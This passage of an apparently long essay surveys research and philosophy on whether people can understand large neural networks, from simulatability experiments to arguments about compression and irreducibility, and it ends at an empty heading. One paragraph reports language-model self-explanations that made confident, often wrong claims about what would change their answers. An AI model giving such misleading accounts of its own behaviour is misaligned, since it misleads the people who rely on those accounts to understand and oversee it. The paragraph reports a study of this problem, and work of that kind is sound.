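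The ratings fell after people tried to explain. A later estimate from Rozenblit and Keil's data puts the fall at about half a standard deviation, which is moderately large for a psychology experiment. People were more overconfident about mechanisms than about film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Education doesn't always prevent overconfidence. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field but not everyday ones.

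One explanation is that people confuse using a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English makes this confusion easy. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. A person who uses a language model every day is skilled at getting what she wants from it and could easily mistake this skill for knowledge of what happens inside. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, so the illusion may grow as answers become easier to get.

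The experiments below get round this problem by asking people to predict a model's output.

### Larger models are harder to run

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues paid 1,000 people online to run three small models by hand. They analysed the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each person got a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose total is converted into a probability) and a neural network with three neurons per hidden layer. The trees appeared as flow charts. For the other models, people filled in a worksheet that led them through each multiplication and addition. The models had two to five inputs with no real-world meaning, so background knowledge didn't help.

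After running each model, people saw the same input with one number slightly changed and had to predict the new answer. This time, the worksheet showed their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. A person who guessed would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
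| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

When the input was changed, people did not do statistically significantly better than chance on the neural networks. They could follow the worksheet often enough to get some answers right, but this gave them little idea of how the network would respond to a small change.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that a computer performs on each input. In one of their trees, an input that went through five questions took 17 operations, and one that went through ten took 32. With every type of model, people took longer when there were more operations, and with trees they also made more mistakes. Some people spent over half an hour on a neural network. People consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that models may become too hard to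 simulate somewhere above 100 operations. But none of the trees or logistic regressions needed that many, so the experiment doesn't show whether people failed because of the number of operations or because the models were neural networks.

Other things besides the number of operations slow people down. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to an alien. One rule might recommend spices, or vegetables and grains, if the alien was calm, or if it was nodding and the weather was sunny. They wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one feature at a time. They recruited 900 people, but only 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis, so the results describe people who were already fairly good at the task.

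Each extra line in a set of rules added about one second to people's response time, and each new concept (a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules) added about six seconds. Repeating individual conditions made no clear difference to response time. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

In some versions of the rules, Lage and colleagues defined a recurring combination once and then referred to it by name. In others, they wrote out the whole combination every time. They expected names to make people faster, but people took between 8 and 13 seconds longer with them. Naming a repeated combination is a standard way to shorten a description, so this is direct evidence that a more compressed description can be slower to run in the head. The effect might shrink with practice, since these people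 met each alien's concepts only once, whereas an engineer might use the same concept for years.

Lage and colleagues also asked people whether changing one observation would affect whether a recommendation was correct. People took longer to answer these counterfactual questions than forward ones and got more of them wrong, even though they could see the rules.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

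In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can run a model in their heads notice when it goes wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions.

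For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who could see all eight weights were the worst, even compared with people who could see no weights. They could have calculated the exact prediction with eight multiplications and some addition, but most evidently didn't, and the extra numbers seem to have made it harder to guess roughly. Lipton's point about large linear models apparently also applies to quite small ones when people are in a hurry.

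The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the model's weights had the information they needed to spot the error, but they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see the weights. A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

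Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between clear and hidden models almost disappeared. This supports the explanation, but the participants were members of the public with no stake in the price, and an estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom without help.

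Simulating a model is therefore a separate skill from judging it. Someone can work out that the model adds $1,050,000 for three bathrooms without questioning whether that amount is reasonable.

### Whether explanations help people predict

Nobody can run a large network by hand, so researchers have tried giving people explanations of its outputs and testing whether this helps them predict what it will do. These tests are easy to get wrong. If an explanation reveals the output, people will "predict" it perfectly. If the network is usually right, people can do well by solving the task themselves and ignoring the network.

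Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They used two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from census-style records whether a person earned over $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's behaviour and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the network's output on an edited version of an input, before and after seeing an explanation of its output on the original. The network was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half.

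Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, collecting over 2,100 answers from 32 students. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around a single input and lists the features that matter most, raised the students' accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. Explanations that compared an input with a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by almost 10 points, from 63 per cent. The other comparisons showed no clear benefit.

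Even these successes are a little doubtful. Hase and Bansal compared five methods in four ways, and if no method did anything, about one of those 20 comparisons would still pass the usual statistical threshold by luck, so chance could account for at least one of the two that did. The students also rated the explanations, and their ratings didn't predict which explanations helped, which is what the research on explanatory depth would lead one to expect.

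A larger study with images also gave mixed results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic situations. These methods mark the parts of an input that mattered most to the output, and how much they helped varied widely between situations. The researchers conclude that the field needs new kinds of explanation as well as better versions of existing ones.

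Language models have since provided a new kind, because they can explain their own answers in plain words. Researchers test these explanations much as Hase and Bansal did. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), x is the original input, y the model's answer, e the explanation, and x_cf a changed input. A predictor P guesses the model's answer to x_cf twice:

without the explanation: P(x, y, x_cf)

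with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x_cf)

The value of an explanation is how much more accurately people predict the model with it than without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this design with both people and language models as predictors. According to the paper, the gain can be close to zero because people already predict well without help, and accuracy can fall if explanations mislead them.

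*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found explanations that did mislead. Five language models predicted the behavior of two Qwen language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations didn't improve the predictions for either model. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change an answer. Mayne and colleagues had reported a positive result earlier in 2026, possibly because they used different tasks.

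Language models are cheaper than human volunteers, but they may be poor substitutes for them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model acting as the predictor can bypass the explanation. It might, for instance, solve the problem itself and assume that the other model does the same. Language models can also take in pages of detail at once, whereas people can hold only about four items in mind. An explanation that helps a language model predict could therefore be useless to a person, and a person could still learn from one that adds nothing for a strong language model. So the recent results are discouraging evidence about the accuracy of self-explanations, but weaker evidence about how well people could use accurate ones.

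### Whether prediction is enough

People who can predict a model's behaviour do not always understand why it behaves that way. For example, if a network judges 90 per cent of film reviews correctly, anyone who can read a review can predict its output about 90 per cent of the time without knowing anything about networks. Hase and Bansal take precautions against this, though they value prediction tests because they think a person who can predict a model's behaviour understands the reasons for it.

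People can also predict from habit. Suppose that answers 2 and 3 are always the same on the forms people send in, because the two questions are nearly the same. Someone who has watched model A handle thousands of forms might decide that it outputs yes when answers 3 and 5 are both yes. She would predict every verdict correctly for years, but she would be wrong about how the model works. A form on which only answer 2 had changed would reveal the mistake.

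This is why counterfactual questions are the better test, especially with inputs unlike those people have already seen. Someone who relies on habit has only learned which things usually occur together, and the changed input breaks that pattern. Psychologists still disagree about how often people's predictions about the physical world come from such habits. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes one view in which people predict where a ball will go by running a mental model of its motion, and another in which they use learned shortcuts that are quick and good enough but don't adapt well to new situations.

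People can predict something correctly by simulating it and still be unable to explain their prediction. Hegarty describes an experiment in which Schwartz showed people two glasses, one wide and one narrow, filled with water to the same height, and asked how far each would tilt before the water began to pour. When people answered from what they knew, they did very badly. When they closed their eyes and tilted an empty glass, or just imagined tilting it, they were almost always right. There was no relation between the answers they gave by the two methods.

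With the pencil calculation for Karpathy's network, a patient person could answer any forward or counterfactual question about the network without error, at ten hours a letter. On a strict reading of the prediction test, she would understand the network completely. Yet she would know no more than before about why the network produces one letter rather than another. Lipton's requirement of "reasonable" time might rule her out, but a calculator would make her faster without teaching her any more about this, so her speed isn't really the problem.

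Failing a prediction test is more informative than passing one. A person who can't say even roughly how a model would respond to a simple change probably doesn't understand that part of its behaviour, even if she feels she does. Model D is a partial exception, because someone can know its entire mechanism and still fail. If someone passes, the natural next step is to ask for her reasons. The person who has watched model A for years would answer "because 3 and 5 were both yes", and anyone who knew the rule could see from this that she had been right by luck.

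## Understanding without a complete model in the head

Model A is both short and easy to run in the head, but understanding may not always require such a model. The view that nobody will understand a large network until someone reduces it to something like model A resembles Lord Kelvin's view of physics in the nineteenth century. His test of whether physicists understood a subject was "Can we make a mechanical model of it?", as *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) recounts. Physicists had to give up this test when quantum theory came along, because mechanical models don't work there. The argument for the similar view of learned models is simple, and each step is worth checking.

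### The argument for a compact inner model

1. A person who understands something can correctly answer what-if questions about it, such as what would happen if one part changed.
2. To answer these questions, she needs a model of the thing in her head that she can run.
3. People can hold and run very little in their heads.
4. Therefore, anyone who understands something has a compact model of it in her head.

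This conclusion does not by itself rule out understanding a large network. A cardiologist's inner model of the heart is compact because it leaves out almost everything about the heart's billions of cells. To show that nobody can understand a network without a short description of all of it, the argument also needs the premise that the inner model must be complete. That premise is not among the numbered steps, and it is the hardest part to defend.

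### Answering what-if questions

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, defend a stronger version of step 1. They say that understanding a phenomenon simply is the ability to make correct what-if inferences about it. A person understands the phenomenon better when she can make more of these inferences and make them more precisely. The inferences include answers to questions about how to bring about a desired result.

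Critics of this view say that someone can give the right answers without understanding. *Understanding Physics* (Hubert, 2021) quotes the philosopher Stephen Grimm, who points out that a person might have formulas that let her predict and control a system that is still a black box to her. The person who works through Karpathy's network with a pencil is in this position. But these cases don't contradict step 1, which is only that people who understand can answer what-if questions, not that everyone who can answer them understands.

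A counterexample would be someone who understands but can't answer questions. Kareem Khalifa's theory might seem to allow this, because it counts believing a roughly correct explanation as minimal understanding. In *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*, De Haro and de Regt (2018) discuss a student who says that global warming happens "because of the greenhouse effect". They think he may know the cause without understanding it, since he may not be able to work out what follows from it in particular cases. Khalifa could say that the student understands a little. But the student could probably also say that less carbon dioxide would mean less warming, and one right answer seems about enough for minimal understanding.

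Someone who has memorised model D's scrambling rule is a harder case, but she can say what a change would do within one round. She seems to understand a single round but not the combined effect of 1,000. So step 1 holds up well if it requires some correct answers about the aspect the person is supposed to understand.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

Step 2 is more doubtful. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed that scientists understand phenomena by means of theories that are intelligible to them, and that which theories are intelligible can change over time. De Regt later revised the proposal. The current version, which de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) set out in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, has three parts:

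- **Understanding a phenomenon.** Scientists understand a phenomenon P if and only if they have an explanation of P that rests on an intelligible theory T, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself.
- **Intelligibility.** This is the value that scientists place on whatever qualities of T make it easier for them to use.
- **A test of intelligibility.** T is intelligible to scientists in context C if they can tell, qualitatively and with no exact calculation, what its characteristic consequences are.

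Passing the test shows that a theory is intelligible, but a theory that fails might be intelligible in some other way. De Regt and his co-authors think the test is useful mainly in the physical sciences, where theories are usually mathematical.

Suppose someone puts a sealed one-litre can of gas on a stove. According to the kinetic theory, the gas consists of flying molecules that move faster on average when the gas is hotter. A physicist can see straight away that the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. She doesn't need to calculate by how much or follow each of the can's 25 billion trillion molecules.

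A defender of step 2 could reply that the physicist does run an inner model, made of a few imagined molecules bouncing around in a box. That may well be how many people do it. But people can answer other what-if questions without running a model. Anyone who knows that energy is conserved can say, without imagining the ride, that a roller-coaster car with no motor, released from rest, will never climb higher than its starting point, whatever the shape of the track.

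The physicist Erwin Schrödinger held that we can't understand what we can't picture in space and time. Werner Heisenberg, whose version of quantum mechanics was hard to picture, disagreed. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) quotes his 1927 view that we understand a theory when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that it never leads to contradictions. De Haro and de Regt side with Heisenberg and argue that physicists could understand even theories in which space and time don't exist at the basic level, because physicists have tools besides pictures.

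So step 2 requires too much. A person needs something in her head that lets her reach the answer, but it can be a general rule rather than a model she runs.

The criterion also helps with a case from the previous section. The person who had watched model A for years could predict its verdicts, but she had no correct theory of the model from which the verdicts followed. For a large network, passing de Regt's test would mean having a theory of the network and being able to see roughly what the theory implies. (*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts the criterion partly because it can serve as a practical test.)

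### Letting a tool do the running

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski object to step 2 on different grounds, arguing that the model can be outside the head. Their example is Schelling's checkerboard. If everyone wanted to be in the majority among their neighbours, we could easily see without a board that the two groups would separate. Under Schelling's rule, people move only to avoid being in a small minority, and each move changes the neighbourhoods others are reacting to. Nobody can keep track of this in their head, so researchers need a board or a computer to find out what happens.

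The simulation lets researchers answer what-if questions that they couldn't answer before. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that the researcher and the tool together understand segregation. They accept that understanding might require a suitable inner model, but they point out that we judge whether someone's inner model is right by the answers she gives, so the answers matter more. They also suggest measuring how much understanding a tool adds by comparing the correct what-if inferences that people make with and without it.

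This seems to prove too much. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight language model and run it on any input, so the person and the computer together can answer every question about what the model would output. If that were enough for understanding, interpretability researchers would have nothing left to learn about these models.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski distinguish between using a simulation and understanding it. They note that many researchers run software that other people wrote and don't know all of its assumptions. Such a researcher can't say what would happen if part of the simulation were different, or which situations the simulation applies to. Someone who understands a model knows which parts matter most and can adapt it to new problems.

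The owner of a downloaded network can change any weight and run the network again, but there are billions of weights and she has no idea which changes are worth trying. A computer can search through some of them for her, but she still needs enough understanding in her own head to decide what to search for and interpret the results.

Astrophysicists already divide the work like this. When a massive black hole tears a star apart, the signal sometimes includes visible and ultraviolet light, and it wasn't clear why. De Regt and his co-authors describe a 2024 simulation by Price and colleagues, which used general relativity to work out how the star's gas would move. The simulated gas formed a bubble around the star's remains, and the bubble's surface was at the right temperature to emit this light. An astrophysicist couldn't do the calculation in her head, but she can remember the short causal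 story that came out of it and use it to think about other stars.

### Dividing the work among people

The evidence for step 3 is strong, but it is about individuals, and science is mostly a group activity. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that scientific understanding belongs to the community and consists of what its members can work out together. Rice (2022), in *Scientific Representation and Understanding*, also argues that understanding is communal and adds that it changes over time. Perhaps a thousand engineers together could understand a network far too big for any one of them.

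The philosopher Kenneth Boyd has raised a worry about whether groups can understand things. Many philosophers think that understanding something involves grasping it. If each member of a group holds only a small piece, perhaps nobody grasps the thing at all, and then it is unclear how the group could understand it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone on Earth received an equal share of Kimi K3's parameters, about 340 each. With enough patience, they could pass numbers around and work out the model's next word, but nobody would know why it was that word.

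One possible reply is that "grasping" adds nothing. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) ask what it would take to understand something as well as anyone conceivably could, and they don't include grasping among the requirements. They argue that the word can mean either the feeling of things falling into place, which is a matter for psychology, or the ability to use information to explain, infer, predict and act, which the requirement that a theory be intelligible already covers. If even the best possible understanding doesn't need a special act of grasping, ordinary understanding doesn't either.

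If Hubert and Malfatti are right, Boyd's worry becomes a question about what the group's members can do. In the worldwide calculation, people can multiply and pass on results, but nobody can say anything useful about the model. In a good laboratory, a specialist can answer what-if questions about her part of a project, and her colleagues know enough to ask the right ones and use her answers. It seems reasonable to say that the laboratory understands the project but humanity doesn't understand Kimi K3. So dividing up a network helps only if a person can understand each piece, which isn't the case for 340 arbitrary parameters.

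Hubert and Malfatti also reject what philosophers call transparency, Linda Zagzebski's claim that nobody can understand something without understanding that she understands it. (The term doesn't refer here to open code or weights.) They reply that people often think they understand when they don't, and that someone could understand a thing perfectly but suspect that there was more to learn. They add that perfect awareness of our own understanding might be harmful, because we would stop asking questions. If understanding had to be transparent, it would be natural to want one member of a group who could look over the whole model in her mind and vouch for it. Without that requirement, it is easier to accept that nobody in the group has the whole picture.

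### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Even a group rarely has a complete and accurate model of what it studies. The ideal gas law says that

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. Physicists can derive this law by assuming that molecules have no size and exert no forces on one another. Both assumptions are false. Yet the law is accurate to within about a tenth of a per cent for air at ordinary temperatures and pressures, and it is a large part of how people understand gases.

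The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that scientists may replace today's idealisations but don't expect ever to do without such falsehoods. Angela Potochnik, who has written a book on idealisation, argues that because the world is complicated and human minds are limited, scientists look for particular causal patterns, and false assumptions help by removing details that would hide them. If Elgin and Potochnik are right, we shouldn't ask for completeness. A physicist who insisted on including the exact size and shape of every molecule would understand less about why a heated can bursts.

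Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers have argued that even wildly false theories can give understanding. One of their examples is the old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, when in fact they take up oxygen. Hubert and Malfatti reply that a modern chemist can find some truth in the phlogiston theory, because a burning substance does lose some of its electrons to the oxygen. In their view, a false theory gives understanding only to people who can tell which parts of it to believe. That seems right, though it also suggests that eighteenth-century chemists understood less than they thought, because they couldn't tell which parts to believe.

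A person can use an incomplete description of a network, but needs some idea of when it will fail. Physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at very high pressures, where molecules are so crowded that their size matters. People who simplify a network usually don't know where their description breaks down. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, had to search for a long time to find cases where their short description of a language model failed badly.

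### Understanding the world with an opaque model

People may also want to use a network to understand the world, and Sullivan holds that the network's opacity is not the main obstacle to this. Her argument starts with Schelling's model, which programmers can write in many different ways. A sociologist can learn something about segregation from the model without knowing which way they chose.

Sullivan then compares neural networks that are similarly opaque. One classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or not. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with whether it is cancerous, so the link between this model and the world is well supported. Another network was supposed to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There was little evidence for any connection that would make sense of its predictions, so it gave little understanding,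 however accurate it was. Since both networks are opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference in understanding comes from the evidence for the link.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this depends on what "understanding" means. They accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding, but not for the kind that involves being able to explain why something happens. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski similarly say that nobody can understand a phenomenon with a model without also understanding the model. Sullivan could answer that a general idea of how a network was trained and what it responds to is enough. She does accept that a model would be no help if people knew nothing about it, even at the most general level, so the disagreement is about how much they need to know.

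The melanoma case suggests that a person needs to know quite a lot. The evidence connecting moles with cancer predates the network. The network showed that a photograph contains enough information for an accurate diagnosis, but that doesn't explain anything about melanoma. A dermatologist who wants to know whether a smoother edge would have made a particular mole less suspicious can edit the photograph and run the network again, but this only tells her how the network responds. To learn something new about moles, she has to find out which features the network uses and then check whether they matter in real skin. So Sullivan is right that an opaque network can contribute to understanding, but much of the explaining still has to be done, and some of it involves looking inside the network.

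### Understanding as a skill

Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025) puts less weight on inner models and explanations. On his account, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it reliably in pursuit of her goals and deserves credit for having learned them. He distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Someone with perfect eyesight can see more detail than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but doesn't understand more because of it. A radiologist who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays understands something, even if she can't spell out her method.

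Stuart thinks such skills come in degrees, and that groups can have them too. He says any laboratory that uses AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding. The network provides abilities that no human has, and the scientists provide the skill and take responsibility for the results. AlphaFold itself doesn't understand anything on this account, because Stuart thinks, like most philosophers, that current AI systems can't be responsible for what they do.

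The requirement of credit is questionable. Suppose one radiologist trained for ten years and another picked up the same skill in a month with hardly any effort. They spot the same tumours and answer questions equally well. The first may deserve more praise, but it is hard to see why she would understand X-rays any better.

Stuart's account also makes one kind of understanding of a learned model fairly easy to achieve. A person who has spent years getting a language model to do what she wants has real skill, and Stuart would say that she understands what can be done with it. This understanding is useful and doesn't require any knowledge of the network's internals. But it differs from knowing why the model responds as it does, and her skill might not carry over to an unfamiliar task or a new version of the model.

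### The weakest claim that survives

According to the original argument, understanding requires a compact model of the whole system that a person can run in her head. Most of these requirements are unnecessary. A person can answer some what-if questions from a general rule, without running anything. Computers can do the calculations, colleagues can handle the other parts, and the description she uses can be incomplete and partly false.

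To understand some aspect of how a learned model behaves, a person needs only a mental model that is small enough to use, lets her predict roughly how that aspect would respond to at least some changes, and gives her some idea of when those predictions will be wrong. In a group, each member needs this for their own part and must know enough about the other parts to use the other members' answers.

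On this version of the claim, a network would be beyond human understanding if its behaviour were like model C's table, with no patterns or parts that a person could pick out and use. Having trillions of parameters would not be enough on its own.

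## Arguments that very large learned models cannot be understood

No person could understand a network that behaved like model C's table. Some researchers think very large networks come close to this, because they have learned too many unrelated things for any short description to cover. Others accept that useful descriptions may exist, but argue that these would leave out too much or that nobody has a practical way to find them.

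### A complicated world inside the network

Lillicrap and Kording are mainly interested in the brain, and they use trained networks as an easier case. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. So far, people have needed a compact description of a system in order to understand it in any meaningful way.
2. A network that does a broad range of tasks as well as people do has to store a great many facts about the world.
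3. The world is complicated, and most of these facts don't follow from a few principles, so they don't compress.
4. Therefore, the trained network has no compact description that could still do the tasks.
5. Therefore, at least for now, people can't meaningfully understand the trained network, although they can understand the short recipe for training it.

Their example of knowledge that doesn't compress is what adults know about balloons. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. Nobody could infer the song from the material. People know such facts about roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and they also seem to store over a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that matches people needs similar information, and it gets nearly all of it from the training data.

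Lillicrap and Kording also point to attempts to compress networks. In 2019, engineers could not easily shrink a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't understand the smaller versions either.

Premise 1 is a generalisation from experience, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find a way to reason about systems that aren't compact. Anatomists have arguably done so already. But Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding standard, saying that a good language for describing trained networks would let engineers write a network that recognises images or plays Go instead of training one. Hardly anyone understands a living thing in this sense, since even a cardiologist can't build a heart.

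### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording explain compression by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but they say that a player who follows just three rules will never lose. (How many rules it takes depends on what counts as one rule. Winning when you can, blocking when you must and otherwise preferring the centre and then the corners isn't quite enough, because an opponent who holds two opposite corners can set up two threats at once.)

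Nobody knows how many rules a player would need for Go. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules as heavy-tailed, which means that after learning any reasonable number of them, a player could still improve her game a good deal by learning the rest. They think this is why people have largely failed to distil Go into books.

They blame this partly on the number of possible games. If a game lasts 800 moves and each move offers 100 reasonable choices, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, and knowledge that rules out half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. But the number of games is a poor guide to how hard it is to describe good play. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 20 heaps of 100 counters, there are over 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible games. Yet perfect play takes only one rule: write the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave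 an even number of ones in every column.

A program for perfect Go would also be short. It would follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the move that guarantees the best result. No computer could ever finish the search, so the program, like model D, is easy to describe but impossible to run to completion. Lillicrap and Kording say specifically that the "instantaneous valuation" of a position, which a strong player sees at a glance, has no known compact form.

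A Go network trained only by playing against itself contains no information about balloons or anything else outside the game, so premises 2 and 3 don't apply to it. It is still hard to understand, because its weights replace an impossibly long search, and nobody knows a short set of rules that could replace that search and run in a reasonable time.

### The comparison with temperature and pressure

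Physicists can predict a lot about a gas from its temperature and pressure, without knowing the position of every atom. Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a similar middle level. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms in a gas are all the same and keep traces of their past only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of events since birth. They add that no compact description could do what the brain does in a complicated environment.

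The reply applies to networks, since swapping two weights can change the output, whereas swapping two identical molecules makes no difference. Simple averaging therefore probably won't work, but there are other ways to summarise a network. Economists can say that higher interest rates tend to reduce borrowing, even though companies all differ and each has its own long history. Even temperature and pressure would fail the test of doing what the system does, because nobody can use them to predict where a particular molecule will go next.

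Lillicrap and Kording accept that a middle-level description with some errors could be useful for simpler abilities, such as eye movements. They also leave open whether people can ever understand a network trained on ImageNet. People may eventually succeed, since researchers have complete information about the network and can run any experiment they like. Understanding it may also be possible only for a superhuman AI, or it may be impossible, in which case they would like someone to look for a proof.

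### Complex systems and lost exceptions

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against explaining networks part by part. They describe large networks as complex systems, like the weather and the brain, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly and the whole behaves in ways that a few parts would not. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that starting from neurons will work any better for understanding networks.

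Skeptics also compare networks with people, who often can't explain their own decisions. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces may have no idea why. If people can't spell out their own reasoning, it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a network that is about as complex.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a leading model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation of about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation existed, they say, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller and more efficient. This assumes that an explanation has to be able to do the model's job. But an explanation can be accurate and helpful without doing that, just as a page about how a library arranges its books can help readers without replacing the books.

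Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger point about exceptions. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and a summary leaves these out first. They are also often the cases in which a model does harm. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that looking for explanations can make learners overlook exceptions.

They still aim to understand networks, and they recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists start from pressure systems. Their conclusion that networks cannot be understood part by part is compatible with a good deal of understanding at a higher level.

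### When the only way to find out is to run it

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result in appreciably fewer steps than the process takes. A row of 700 gears is reducible, because you can tell which way the last one turns by counting the gears. Even model D is partly reducible, because its rows must start to repeat within 256 rounds. If the form had 256 questions instead of eight, the rows might take longer to repeat than any computer could run, and there might be no shortcut.

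Some writers on AI safety think that advanced AI agents will be irreducible. An agent's actions change its surroundings, and the agent responds to those changes. If there is no shortcut for predicting this process, studying the agent's weights won't reveal in advance everything it will do. The quickest way to find out would be to put the agent in those surroundings and watch, which is a poor option if it might be dangerous.

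Nobody has proved that any trained network is irreducible, and proving that no shortcut exists is usually very hard. But even if large networks are irreducible, people could still understand a lot about them. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. No program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Yet anyone can learn that a glider, a certain group of five live cells, moves one square diagonally every four steps as long as nothing gets in its way. Similarly, an ecologist may be unable to say which tree will fill a gap in a forest but still predict roughly which species the forest will contain.

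Irreducibility would therefore rule out predicting every detail of a system's behaviour without running it. This is a serious problem for someone who needs a guarantee about how an agent will behave in new surroundings. Someone who wants to know what a network does with a particular input can run it on a computer, so irreducibility would only prevent them from working out the answer unaided.

### What Rao's theorem rules out

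A theorem might seem to settle the matter, but what it rules out depends on how it defines an explanation. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an explanation as a second model that takes the same inputs as the first and approximates its outputs. The simpler the explanation, the lower its Kolmogorov complexity K. Rao proves that for a model f and an explanation g,

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

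where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The proof is very short. If g gave the same output as f on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so f couldn't be more complex than g.

The theorem guarantees only that an explanation will make at least one mistake. There are about 10³⁰ ways to fill in a form with 100 yes/no questions, and nobody would mind an explanation that was wrong about one of them.

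Rao's definition also excludes many ordinary explanations. For example, "The verdict never depends on answer 7" is always true of model A. This statement is much shorter than a full description of a complicated model, but it gives no verdict on any form, so it isn't a copy of the model. The theorem doesn't apply to statements like this.

Rao then argues that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error all at once. The argument also assumes that people can't follow explanations above some fixed complexity, and that unrestricted models will exceed it. Every complete explanation that people can follow will then be wrong somewhere. Rao says that the error stops being negligible as models become more complex, but the proof shows only that the error is at least the smallest possible size of a single mistake, which needn't grow with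 the model. So for yes/no verdicts, the result holds if regulators won't accept even one mistake, but not if they will accept explanations that are almost never wrong.

Rao's other results are more encouraging. For a given complexity, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one input is at least as accurate there as the best explanation of its behaviour everywhere. It also helps if realistic inputs vary in only a few ways. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 numbers, and an explanation divides each number's range into ten parts and gives one output for each combination. It would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. If realistic inputs vary in only ten independent ways, it would need around 10¹⁰, provided the model's output changes smoothly. That is still too many for anyone to read, so a person would also need some pattern in the entries.

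### How hard explanations are to find

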